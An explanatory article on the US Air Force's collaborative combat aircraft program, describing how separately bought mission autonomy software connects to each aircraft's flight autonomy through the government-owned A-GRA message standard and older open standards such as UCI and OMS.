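# Autonomy Software and the Government Reference Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft

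## What collaborative combat aircraft are and what their software does

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly and fight alongside its crewed fighters. A pilot in one of those fighters sets a task, and software aboard the uncrewed aircraft works out how to do it. The Air Force buys the software and the aircraft under separate contracts. It also owns the standard that connects the software to the aircraft, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a common set of messages that every supplier has to use.

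### The aircraft and the pilots who direct them

Interest in CCA comes mostly from the fact that fighters are expensive and slow to build. FlightGlobal (2026) describes the uncrewed jets as critical to getting around both limits. The price of a CCA is secret, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the officer responsible for buying fighters and advanced aircraft, has said only that it meets or beats a target of one-third of the price of an F-35. That is less than about $30 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

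The Air Force presents CCA as an enhancement to crewed fighters, not a replacement. Its 2025 report to Congress, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes pairing them with fifth-generation fighters (the stealthy F-22 and F-35) "in a counter air role", which means against enemy aircraft. CCA at scattered bases could also add sensors or long-range weapons to the fleet. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, also sees them as a way to confuse enemy aircraft.

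The plans pair CCAs with three crewed fighters, the F-22, the F-35A and the sixth-generation F-47. Air Force officials call the controlling pilot the "quarterback", after the American football player who calls the plays. F-22 pilots will do this job first, Trevithick (2026) reported in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* in October, when one of them directed a CCA in flight for the first time. The pilot gave "high-level directives", according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

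The Air Force buys CCA in batches called increments. Increment 1 consists of two designs, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. Prototypes have a Y prefix, so the YFQ-44A in test reports is the same design as the FQ-44A on order. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that the General Atomics aircraft can carry missiles in an internal bay, which helps keep its radar signature small, while Anduril's carries everything under its wings. General Atomics built its jet as one of a family of drones with a common core. Anduril started from a drone meant to play the enemy in pilot training. Mission software for both aircraft has to handle these differences or rely on something else to hide them.

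Increment 1 aircraft will initially use air-to-air weapons, take tasks from pilots in crewed aircraft and send sensor data back to them, according to FlightGlobal. The broader goals for CCA also include ground strikes, reconnaissance and jamming.

The planned fleet has grown. When the Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026, it spoke of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September the figure was at least 500 by 2032, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. Rogoway counts all 500 as Increment 1. The long-term aim is about 1,000 CCA of various types. A software choice first made with 150 aircraft in mind could end up applying to several times that number.

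### Two layers of software

Press reports about "AI pilots" tend to run together two kinds of software that different teams write, and often different companies.

The aircraft's maker supplies its flight autonomy. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* relays Anduril's definition, in which flight autonomy handles the safety-critical work of takeoff, level flight, navigation between waypoints and landing. General Atomics was describing flight autonomy when it announced that its prototypes had taken off and landed at the push of a button.

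Mission autonomy is the software that the Air Force buys separately. It lets a CCA take complex action on basic directions from a pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). Shield AI, one of the suppliers, gives the examples of rerouting around a no-fly zone and responding to unexpected conditions.

To see how the two divide the work, suppose an F-22 pilot tells a CCA to fly a combat air patrol, which means guarding a stretch of sky against enemy aircraft.

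1. The mission autonomy chooses where to patrol. It might pick an oval track, at a certain height and speed, that keeps the aircraft's sensors pointing towards the likely threat for as much of each lap as possible.
2. It passes the flight autonomy an instruction to fly that track.
3. The flight autonomy works the control surfaces and the engine so that the aircraft follows the track, correcting for wind and for the weight of fuel and missiles.
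4. If the mission autonomy asks for something that the airframe cannot do, such as a turn tight enough to overstress the wings, the flight autonomy rejects the request. The mission autonomy then has to find another way to do the job.
5. If an intruder appears, the mission autonomy works out how to respond within the pilot's orders. For the flight autonomy the intruder changes nothing except the next instruction.

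The Air Force and the Navy have both flown versions of this task on stand-in aircraft. In February 2026, The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reported that an F-22 pilot had directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, to fly combat air patrol profiles, change waypoints and carry out simulated engagements. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, describes a test in which a virtual pilot in a simulated F/A-18 fighter directed two real BQM-177A target drones to defend patrol locations. When two simulated adversaries moved in, the drones responded as tasked. Neither drone is a CCA and no real enemy took part, so the tests are better evidence for the division of labour than for skill in combat. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that several actual CCA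 later flew in formation and used beyond-visual-range tactics under Shield AI's software, in November 2026.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit flies CCA to develop tactics, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Like a human pilot, mission autonomy decides what the aircraft should do, but it cannot move the controls directly. It must send requests to software built by another company, or at least another team, which moves them.

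Tactics change often, and the separation is mainly meant to let the Air Force update the mission software just as often without putting the aircraft's basic safety in doubt (*Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Safety has already been a problem in the program. In April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff, and General Atomics grounded the type for about six weeks before resuming flights with a software fix.

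### Vendor lock and open systems

The other motive is commercial. Fighter software has normally been subject to vendor lock, meaning that the buyer depends on one supplier because only that supplier can change or replace some part of the system. A fighter runs on a large central program, the operational flight program, which its maker usually controls. *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of U.S. Air Force briefing slides, uses the F-15 and the F-22 as notional examples of aircraft with "vendor locked" programs. To add functions to the F-22's central program, the Air Force has to go to Lockheed Martin, the maker, and accept its price and schedule. One workaround in the slides is to build a small open section inside the locked system and put new functions there.

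A modular open systems approach is meant to avoid the problem from the start. The buyer has the system built as separable parts and fixes the interfaces between them in published or government-owned standards, so another company can replace one part without help from the company that made the rest. The U.S. Air Force classes A-GRA as such an approach in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Smith (2026) reported in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that the Air Force published A-GRA in July 2026 with a companion standard for mission systems, and that both keep mission software separate from safety-critical flight systems.

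"Open" here refers to the interface. The code on either side of it can stay private, and the Air Force pays for licences to use the mission software. An open interface also doesn't guarantee that software will be easy to swap. The standard's public page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, promises that software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months", but this is a goal that needs flight evidence to support it.

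Mission software that does not depend on one airframe began with Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory program. A speaker in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* named Skyborg as one of the foundations of CCA.

### Who is involved

Colonel Helfrich is the Air Force's portfolio acquisition executive for fighters and advanced aircraft. His office buys both the aircraft and the software, and he makes most of the public statements about the program's plans. Another Air Force office, the Agile Development Office, works on the open architectures.

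The two aircraft makers are General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, an established drone builder, and Anduril Industries, a much younger company. Both won production contracts in a new competition for which the Air Force also invited bids from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

Six companies hold contracts for mission autonomy, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*:

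- Anduril, whose product is Lattice
- Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the defence company RTX, whose product is Sidekick
- Shield AI, a start-up founded in 2015, whose product is Hivemind
- General Atomics
- Lockheed Martin
- Northrop Grumman, which has flown software called Prism on its own test aircraft

The three front runners, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, have funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. Helfrich told Breaking Defense (2026) that the Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027 and to keep all six companies in the pool as a backup. Both aircraft makers, one of which is Anduril, are among the six, so a single company could still supply both the aircraft and its mission software, even though the Air Force buys them separately. Anduril says separate teams do the two kinds of work.

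The Experimental Operations Unit, which Jensen commands, represents the eventual users. The Air Force formed it in 2025 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*. Its members fly CCA to work out tactics and give feedback to the software suppliers. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Jensen says that operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, prepared and controlled the YFQ-44A on every sortie of an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

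### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The Air Force picks General Atomics and Anduril to build and test prototypes | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| August 2025 | The YFQ-42A makes its first flight | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| February 2026 | Separately bought mission software flies both prototypes for the first time: Sidekick the YFQ-42A, Hivemind the YFQ-44A | FlightGlobal |
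| 17 June 2026 | The Air Force orders both aircraft into production and announces its six software suppliers | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 15 July 2026 | The Air Force announces that a YFQ-44A has fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target | U.S. Air Force |
| 29 July 2026 | Press reports the publication of A-GRA | Smith |
| 16 October 2026 | Press reports the first control of an FQ-44 by an F-22 pilot in flight | Trevithick |
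| 30 November 2026 | Press reports the YFQ-42A's first AIM-120 shot, from its internal bay | Rogoway |

### Two disputes

The program has moved from prototypes to production without settling two arguments. The first is over whether the Air Force should buy the aircraft and its mission software separately. The Air Force holds that doing so keeps suppliers competing and lets it put the best software on any aircraft. The alternative is to make one company responsible for ensuring that the whole aircraft works, but the Air Force would then depend on that company.

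The other is about how much the machine should decide. The Air Force's announcement of the first missile shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and reserves the decision to release a weapon to a human operator. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most critical weapons programs, as saying the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the human makes the decision and the machine carries out the steps around it. The disagreement is over which steps the machine carries out and how much of the decision those steps already contain.

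## How the government architecture separates mission software from the aircraft

Both disputes depend on where the Air Force has drawn the boundary between an aircraft and its mission software, and on what passes across it. A set of agreed messages defines that boundary. Under A-GRA, a company may write its part of the software however it likes, as long as that part sends and accepts these messages in the agreed order. In *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, a set of slides from the Air Force group responsible for the standard, Liu and Noble (2026) call it a "platform agnostic messaging standard", meaning that the messages stay the same whichever aircraft carries the software.

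### The four parties

A-GRA connects mission autonomy, flight autonomy, command and control (the people who direct the aircraft and the displays they use) and mission systems (the aircraft's sensors, radios and weapons). Mission autonomy receives tasks from command and control and information about the aircraft's surroundings from the mission systems, then sends flying instructions to flight autonomy.

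Every compliant aircraft must have flight autonomy, and every compliant mission autonomy product must be able to connect to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The aircraft's maker also builds the vehicle management system, whose computers operate the control surfaces, engine and other basic equipment. Mission autonomy sends flight autonomy instructions such as a route, a patrol track or an order to take off. It must receive an acceptance or refusal, and regular updates on the aircraft's position, speed, fuel and faults. Only decisions that take seconds or minutes cross the boundary between the two.

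The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a 2026 briefing, contrasts the direct control of older remotely piloted aircraft with "intent-based commands and monitoring" for CCA, which nobody on the ground or in the fighter steers by hand. The briefing also describes several controllers with different roles for each aircraft: maintenance crews launch it, air traffic control or the autonomy itself handles it near the airfield, and other platforms give it tactical orders.

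No single company therefore builds the command and control side. For crewed aircraft, the Air Force writes some of it. The Air Force Sustainment Center describes GRACE, a government-owned software environment that runs apart from a crewed aircraft's essential flight systems and can accept updates from outside developers. Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, reports an early result for the command and control side. In August 2025, Colonel John Dayton, then the head of the group that Liu now leads, said that swapping an operator's interface had once taken four months and now took under five hours. This is good evidence that common messages save work. It is weak evidence of how quickly an aircraft could take new mission autonomy, because the swap was done in a laboratory and an operator's display doesn't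 keep an aircraft in the air.

Mission systems have a companion standard, the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA). Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)* compares it to the stable layer in a smartphone that lets many companies write apps for hardware they did not make. The mission autonomy might request a radar search of an area of sky and receive "tracks", the estimated position and movement of each object the search finds. According to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, when Collins's Sidekick flew the YFQ-42A, it exchanged data with the aircraft's mission systems to carry out commands.

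The Air Force has made the aircraft's maker responsible for integrating the mission autonomy into the vehicle, according to U.S. Air Force slides from 2025. Mobility Engineering traces the same arrangement to a 2024 briefing. Buying the autonomy separately therefore still leaves the aircraft company with considerable software work. The arrangement also means that Anduril integrates Shield AI's product into the FQ-44A while selling a rival product.

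### What the standard consists of

A reference architecture, such as A-GRA, is a pattern that many programs share. According to a U.S. Air Force (2024) briefing, the office in charge of an aircraft sets its own requirements in an "objective architecture", and companies then propose "solution architectures" to meet them. The software on an FQ-42A is one company's solution and may differ greatly from another company's.

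The message definitions are the lowest layer of the architecture. A-GRA draws on the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), an older government-owned standard that many aircraft programs use for tasks and reports. Open Arsenal's *open-arsenal/uci* (2026) is the public repository for version 2.5, which was released on 22 January 2026. Its central file is a schema, a machine-readable list of the messages and the fields and values each may contain. A second document describes interaction patterns, which are the groups of messages that belong together in an exchange. UCI covers both commands and plain information, and a program can adopt just the messages it needs.

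Two products can exchange messages with correct fields and still fail to work together. A correctly filled-in patrol order can arrive while the aircraft is on the runway, or come from a fighter that has no authority over it. The Air Force therefore keeps a higher-level model that describes which parts of the whole system communicate with each other, in what circumstances and for what purpose.

Liu and Noble don't define this model's levels, L0, L1 and L2, but their usage gives a fair idea of what each covers. L1 covers interactions between parties, such as mission autonomy and a controlling pilot, and the conditions that must be met before each interaction can begin. The group has been improving "traceability" between L0 and L1, so L0 is probably the broader statement of what the system must do, to which each interaction should trace back. The only L2 item on the slides is a skill for managing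 geographical zones, which suggests that L2 covers particular behaviours.

A software company needs something more practical than a model. The Air Force provides several things:

- The **interface control document** gives engineers the detail of what crosses each boundary.
- The **reference implementation** is government-owned working software that behaves as the standard requires. Liu and Noble call it A-GRI. It includes screens for planning a mission, commanding the aircraft and reviewing the flight afterwards.
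- The **test harness** stands in for the parties that a company does not build. It can send a mission autonomy product the messages that a pilot's display would send, and check the replies.
- The **Autonomy Starter Kit** gives developers a place to begin. According to KBR's *GAME*, a page by the contractor behind an A-GRA simulation environment, the kit contains a physics-based model of an aircraft that belongs to no vendor.

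Together these let a company do much of its work without an aircraft. It can write a behaviour, fly it on the generic aircraft in simulation, and run the harness to find messages it has misread. KBR also offers its environment to the government as a "neutral arbiter" for comparing companies' products, with scenarios that run in real time or faster. That is KBR's description of its own product, but the idea is sound because two products that use the same messages can face the same simulated mission without custom integration for either.

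General Atomics has used the reference implementation outside CCA. Liu and Noble list it on the Gray Eagle, a large surveillance drone, and the much smaller Eaglet, in a scenario that involved electronic intelligence and automatic target recognition. Working code can resolve disagreements that a document leaves open, because two companies that read a sentence differently can check what the government's software does.

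The Air Force announced the public release of A-GRA and AMS GRA on 28 July 2026, according to Smith. In the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, Colonel Liu says the service is "providing the blueprints" for integrating new technology into weapon systems. Six weeks earlier, Liu and Noble had described the planned public package as the interface control document, the test harness and packages of UCI messages. They did not list the starter kit or the reference implementation. According to the Defense Standardization Program's *Modular System Interface (MSI) Repositories*, anyone may read the documents in the Air Force's standards library that are cleared for public release, but people outside the Defense Department have to request an account for the rest.

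Publication helps companies trying to enter the market more than it helps the six that already hold contracts. A newcomer could build and test a product before having any relationship with the program office. To get that product onto a CCA, it would still need a contract, an aircraft and the cooperation of the aircraft's maker.

### Skills

Developers add and replace skills more often than any other part of mission autonomy. A skill is a self-contained behaviour, such as holding a patrol, searching an area or staying out of a zone. Mobility Engineering reports that the consortium behind A-GRA created a software development kit that companies use to build mission autonomy with specific behaviours.

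Defense Advancement reports that an aircraft in an earlier General Atomics test flight combined skills from General Atomics, the company Scientific Systems and a Navy team. A government-furnished "autonomy core" coordinated them. Some skills activated according to the phase of the mission, in the military sequence of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing a target. A human with a tablet could also activate them.

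The core resolves conflicts between skills. A search skill may request a turn north to cover more ground while a zone skill requests a turn south to avoid a boundary. The flight autonomy can follow only one route, so the core has to choose between them before the mission autonomy sends an instruction. Whoever writes the core sets the rules for that choice, and so has more influence over the aircraft's behaviour than the author of any one skill.

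The Air Force could buy a complete mission autonomy product from one company, as in the Increment 1 competition, or a core from one company and skills from several others. Northrop Grumman has tried something close to the second approach by swapping skills from Applied Intuition and Accelint in flight on its own test aircraft. If the Air Force standardises only the outer boundaries of mission autonomy, the winning supplier could keep the inside closed and become the only company able to add a skill. The zone skill at L2 is a sign that the government's model extends to some behaviours inside the boundary, but it does not guarantee that one company's skill will run in another company's core.

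AMS GRA uses "skill" slightly differently, to mean a group of "minimum procurable units" that together provide some capability. These units are pieces of a mission system small enough for the government to buy separately. A radar mode could be a skill in this sense even if it had no role in determining where the aircraft goes.

### A patrol with a forbidden zone

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a CCA to guard a box of airspace that measures 60 nautical miles from west to east and 30 from north to south. The threat is to the east, and the box contains a circle that the aircraft must not enter. The task message might contain the following, with numbers and field names invented for this example.

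| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| From and to | F-22 lead, to CCA 2 |
| Task | Combat air patrol, radar facing east |
| Area | The corners of the box |
| Height | 25,000 to 35,000 feet |
| Time | Begin on arrival, continue for 45 minutes |
| Forbidden zone | A circle of 5 nautical miles' radius, centred 20 miles inside the western edge |
| Reports | Every 30 seconds, and at once if the task cannot continue |

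Before acting on the order, the mission autonomy checks that this F-22 has authority to give the aircraft tactical tasks, that the aircraft is airborne, and that the zone has a complete boundary. If the message gives the circle a centre but no radius, the mission autonomy should reject the order and name the missing value, because a guess could put the aircraft in the wrong place.

If all is well, the pilot should get two replies. The first confirms that the message arrived, and the second that the mission autonomy has accepted the task. A pilot who mistook the first for the second might turn to something else, believing that the box was guarded.

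**Making the plan.** The CCA enters from the west, and the best place to patrol starts 40 miles in. A straight route there would pass through the middle of the forbidden circle. The zone skill finds the conflict, and the planner bends the route around the circle with a 2-mile margin. Because the software has the zone's location early, the detour adds only about 2.5 miles, or 20 seconds at 450 knots.

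At the eastern end, the mission autonomy plans a narrow oval track with a turn radius of 1 nautical mile to keep the radar on the threat.

**Acceptance or refusal.** The plan goes to the flight autonomy, which checks it against the limits of the airframe. In a level turn, the load on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight is

n = √(1 + (v²/gr)²)

where v is the speed, r the radius of the turn and g the acceleration of gravity. At 450 knots and a radius of 1 nautical mile, n comes to about 3.1. If the maker has set a limit of 3 for an aircraft that is carrying missiles, the flight autonomy refuses. The mission autonomy widens the turns to 1.5 miles, which brings the load down to about 2.2, and sends the track again. This time the flight autonomy accepts it.

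The refusal must include a reason. If it said only "rejected", the mission autonomy could not determine whether it had broken a limit on load, height or fuel, and it might try several wrong remedies before finding the right one. The wording of the standard therefore directly affects how well the aircraft fights, even though the standard does not address tactics.

The pilot now receives status reports on whether the aircraft is on its way or on patrol and how many minutes of fuel it has left. Designers must choose how often to send them. Frequent reports give the pilot more current information, but they use up radio capacity and give an enemy more transmissions to detect. Liu and Noble list "status frequency" and acknowledgements among the messages that their group wants to streamline for use over the air.

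Twenty minutes later, a friendly ship prepares to fire missiles through the eastern end of the box, and the F-22 pilot sends a second forbidden zone that covers part of the oval. The CCA is about 11 miles from the new zone and will enter it in 90 seconds on its present track. The mission autonomy moves the whole oval 8 miles west, the flight autonomy accepts the change, and the aircraft turns early.

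The aircraft is still on patrol, but its radar no longer reaches as far east. Reporting only "task continuing" would be true but would mislead the pilot. The mission autonomy should also report that the coverage has shrunk, so that the pilot can send another aircraft to fill the gap. If the new zone had covered most of the box, the mission autonomy should have reported that it could not do the task and waited somewhere safe for new orders.

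Suppose the mission autonomy has a fault and sends a route straight through the zone. A flight autonomy that checks only the airframe's limits will accept the route, because the turns are gentle and the aircraft has plenty of fuel.

To prevent this, the maker could also load forbidden zones into the flight autonomy. That makes sense for zones that protect other people and seldom change, such as the edge of a test range, but less so for tactical zones, which may change every few minutes. Each tactical zone would need a path into the safety-critical software, and the Air Force drew the boundary to keep tactical changes out of that software. Liu and Noble place zone management among the skills, so the mission autonomy is mainly responsible for it.

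Messages can also get lost. If the pilot's display receives no acknowledgement, it may send the order again, and the mission autonomy has to recognise the second copy as the same order. Otherwise it might restart the 45 minutes or plan a second patrol.

### What the standard leaves open

A-GRA does not prescribe how mission autonomy reaches its decisions. One supplier could program the patrol with fixed rules, and another could train a neural network to fly it. Both systems would accept the same task and send the same kinds of report. A pilot might find the rule-based system predictable, and the neural network quicker but harder to understand.

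Compliance also does not measure how well a product fights. Lieutenant Colonel Jensen told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the products built on A-GRA's baseline are neither the same nor completely equal. A company's software could pass every message test by accepting a patrol task promptly and reporting on it accurately, yet still put the patrol in a bad location. The Air Force has to test for that separately, in simulation and in flight.

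The choice of computer is also largely open. UCI does not specify the hardware, operating system, encoding (how bits represent a message) or transport (how the message is carried). This keeps the standard from becoming outdated along with any one technology, but two products that fully comply with UCI may still be unable to exchange messages until the program office or the maker settles these choices for a given aircraft.

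Compliance can also vary between programs. Liu and Noble describe patterns that let each acquisition program tailor which L1 interactions its products must support. A Navy aircraft, for example, needs ship-landing exchanges that an Air Force aircraft does not. Software that complies for one aircraft may therefore lack interactions that another requires, so the description "A-GRA compliant" is incomplete without the program's name.

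The public descriptions of A-GRA, including Open Arsenal's overview and the Air Force's announcement of its release, contain no rule on human permission to fire. The closest reference in Liu and Noble's slides is "auths", which appears in a list of over-the-air messages to streamline. It probably means authorisations, though it could mean authentications, and the slides do not connect it with weapons.

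If the standard does have such a rule, it would naturally belong among the preconditions in the interface control document. A command to release a weapon could require a prior message of consent from an authorised human for that particular target. A compliant product would then have to refuse to proceed without the message, and a test harness could check that refusal thousands of times.

Even then, a message standard can require that consent arrive before release, but it cannot ensure that the human understood the situation, had time to think or had reason to trust the target's identification. Those matters are the responsibility of commanders and are governed by Defense Department policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09. A-GRA compliance alone therefore cannot guarantee an Air Force promise that a human will decide.

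### Gaps in June 2026

Liu and Noble presented their slides on 15 June 2026, two days before the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production and named its six software suppliers. The slides mostly describe problems as already fixed or as future work.

The test harness had lagged behind revisions of the standard, so the group had rebuilt it from the model to keep pace. While it lagged, a company could pass the available tests without meeting the current standard, and would perhaps learn of the mismatch only when its software had to work with another company's. The government's reference implementation was apparently behind the standard too, since one of the group's priorities for its next phase of work was a version that complied with A-GRA 6.0. Another priority was to clear up "tech debt", meaning shortcuts in the code that cause trouble later, in version 6.0 of the starter kit.

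A second weakness lay in the interface between mission autonomy and its controllers. The group had made the L1 interactions more precise, with preconditions that engineers can test, to reduce the risk of joining the two. In the patrol example, if the standard does not settle what happens when a task arrives before the zone it refers to, one supplier's software might reject the task while another's accepts it and waits for the zone. Both are reasonable readings, but a pilot's display that engineers have tested only with the first may show the wrong thing with the second. Ambiguity is worse here than at the boundary with the flight autonomy, because a person in a fighter has to act on the result.

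Some capabilities were not yet available. The slides list the zone management skill, rapid updates to a mission plan, error handling and carrier operations under "Case III" (the Navy's procedures for night and bad weather) as high-priority objectives for flight testing. The patrol needed the first three when the second zone appeared. The slides also list "high-priority gaps" as work for the next phase but do not identify them.

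Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that Merlin Labs, which develops software for flying aircraft without a crew, agreed to work with the Air Force on how A-GRA should handle fault detection, recovery and changes of mission. These are difficult for any architecture that divides an aircraft between companies, because the standard has to specify which software acts first and which must be notified. If a radar fails, the flight autonomy may not need to respond, while the mission autonomy may have to abandon the task. If the engine loses power, the flight autonomy must act at once, and the mission autonomy must be notified soon enough to stop making plans the aircraft can no longer keep up with.

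Despite this, separately bought software had been flying both CCA prototypes since February. Engineers who work side by side can resolve a vague precondition with a phone call, and in a test program they usually do. The Air Force now wants companies that have never worked together to be able to rely on the documents and the harness alone, but its own engineers were still tightening both in June 2026.

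## The older open standards beneath the architecture and their record

A-GRA belongs to a long line of standards that the Air Force has used to make different companies' equipment work together. It takes its messages from one of these standards and has to work alongside several others, each of which covers a different boundary. Their record matters here because the Air Force promoted them with much the same promises of competition and faster upgrades.

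| Standard | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) | Systems that give, carry out and report on mission tasks |
| Open Mission Systems (OMS) | Software services and hardware subsystems within an aircraft |
| Big Iron | Signal-processing software within an electronic warfare system |
| Agile Mission Suite architecture (AMS GRA) | Sensors, processors and mission software; the successor to OMS and Big Iron |
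| Universal Armament Interface (UAI) | An aircraft and the weapons it carries |
| Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA) | The parts inside a weapon |
| Sensor Open Systems Architecture (SOSA) | Circuit cards and the chassis that holds them |
| Future Airborne Capability Environment (FACE) | Avionics software and the computer it runs on |

### UCI and its dialects

UCI began as a standard for commanding drones, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)*. It has since spread to crewed aircraft. Liu and Noble list more than 20 adopters, including the U-2 spy plane, the F-47 and CCA.

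A program that adopts UCI builds its own "program schema" from the messages it needs, as Open Arsenal describes. If the full schema lacks something, the program's engineers can write an extension.

This freedom makes UCI easier to adopt, but it can also stop two adopters' systems from working together. Suppose a program office wants its fighter to be able to order a drone to patrol with its radar off until a certain time, and the schema has no field for that. The fighter's engineers add a field to the patrol message. The drone's engineers met the same need a year earlier by creating a separate message. Both programs use UCI, but somebody has to write a translator that turns the fighter's field into the drone's message. If the drone had no equivalent, the translator would have to either reject the order or drop the radar instruction, in which case the drone would patrol with its radar on.

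Liu and Noble acknowledge in their slides that UCI "lacks a common implementation" and that the extensions programs develop make translation necessary. Their diagram shows translators between a "Version X", a "Version Y" and a "Version BUFF", the last presumably named after the B-52 bomber's nickname.

If each of n dialects has to connect directly to every other, engineers need translators for n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 pairs for six dialects and 190 for twenty. The real number is smaller because many aircraft never need to exchange messages, but the same arithmetic is a standard argument for a common interface. *Universal Command and Control Language Early System Engineering Study* (Dimarogonas, Léveillé and colleagues, 2023), a RAND report, makes this argument. It also cites incompatible implementations and proprietary extensions as a recognised way for a finished standard to fail.

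Encoding can cause problems even without extensions. The RAND report describes tests by MIT Lincoln Laboratory with a message in an Army format. The message took 47 bytes in a fixed binary encoding, 115 in a general-purpose binary encoding, 785 in compressed XML and 2,577 in plain XML, a human-readable text format. The difference hardly mattered on a fast wired network, but on a slow radio network such as Link 16, which many military aircraft use, the choice of encoding could increase the time needed to send a set of messages to several seconds. UCI also leaves the choice of encoding open. Translating between UCI and the Army format could also turn one message into several.

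The Air Force plans to fix this with UCI 3.0, which would define a core message set for mission-level command and control and move everything else into optional "Warfighter Profiles". In the example above, if the order to keep the radar off were a core message, both programs would have to support it in the same form. A message that only tankers need could go into a profile.

This will work only if the core covers most of the messages aircraft need to exchange. Programs will put essential messages into profiles if the core is too small, and those profiles could become the new dialects. If the core is too large, programs will be slow to agree on it and may implement only part of it. Liu and Noble's priorities for the next phase include automatic message translation as well as the release of version 3.0, so the Air Force apparently expects to need translators for some time.

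Some variation is also good engineering. Dimarogonas and colleagues recommend several versions of a command standard, each suited to a different network's capacity, with a simpler shared version to fall back on. A small core could serve as that fallback.

### Standards inside the aircraft

OMS covers the interfaces inside an aircraft between software services, such as a program that combines tracks, and hardware subsystems, such as a radar. Companies have to disclose those interfaces but not how their products work internally, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *OAM Brochure*. A product that uses UCI messages is not necessarily OMS-compliant, because OMS also covers other kinds of data exchange and has its own documentation requirements.

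The brochure gives the example of adding target-recognition software to an aircraft that already has three OMS sensors. Engineers recompile the software with a connecting layer that OMS defines, so that it can receive the sensors' images, video and tracks and send out the targets it recognises. The sensors and the vehicle management system need no changes, but the operator's display and the health-monitoring service do. The laboratory therefore promises "Plug and Talk" rather than plug and play. A new part can exchange data with the rest of the system, but engineers still have to make the other parts use that data properly. Mission autonomy that passes A-GRA's message tests may likewise need further integration work.

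The connecting layer also affects speed. In Air Force Research Laboratory tests that Dimarogonas and colleagues review, delays varied about tenfold between implementations of the layer, and the reference version was significantly slower than the others. A reference implementation, including A-GRA's, can define what a message means without being good enough to use in flight.

Electronic warfare needs much faster exchanges. The RAND team modelled a hypothetical aircraft trying to jam a radio pulse that lasts a thousandth of a second. In almost all cases the aircraft could jam the signal from at least 50 to 60 kilometres away. Adding the overhead of a universal command language, even in the compact 47-byte form, usually cut that range by 10 to 30 kilometres. The language was also hypothetical, so the figures don't measure UCI, but they help explain why electronic warfare has its own framework,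 Big Iron. *A Systematic Approach to Digital Transformation* (Louden, 2024), a set of Air Force slides, places Big Iron inside the electronic warfare subsystem and OMS outside it. A general message standard suits mission autonomy better because its exchanges with the flight autonomy are far slower.

The Air Force is now merging these standards into AMS GRA. Big Iron was merged first, in the January 2026 release, and Liu and Noble report that companies ran Big Iron applications inside the new framework at a joint coding event. OMS is taking longer. Open Arsenal lists it among the "historical standards" that AMS GRA has already incorporated, but in June 2026 Liu and Noble's group was still working out how to map OMS services onto the new architecture's units. The merger gives new programs fewer standards to choose from, but aircraft built to the old ones will have to be converted. The group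 has written a transition guide for Big Iron users.

SOSA and FACE deal with the computers that the autonomy software runs on. SOSA standardises avionics hardware, so that a program can replace a processor or networking card without replacing the whole box. An electronic warfare update for the F-16 pairs a SOSA-aligned chassis with AMS GRA software. FACE is meant to make avionics software portable from one computer to another. Louden recommends it for safety-critical interfaces where a program needs it, which places it closer to flight autonomy than to mission autonomy. Neither standard defines how an aircraft receives a patrol order.

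### Weapons and the figure of six years

The Air Force's most specific claim for open standards concerns UAI. Adding a new guided weapon to an aircraft used to require rewriting part of the aircraft's central program and waiting for the next scheduled update. UAI replaces much of that code with a data file.

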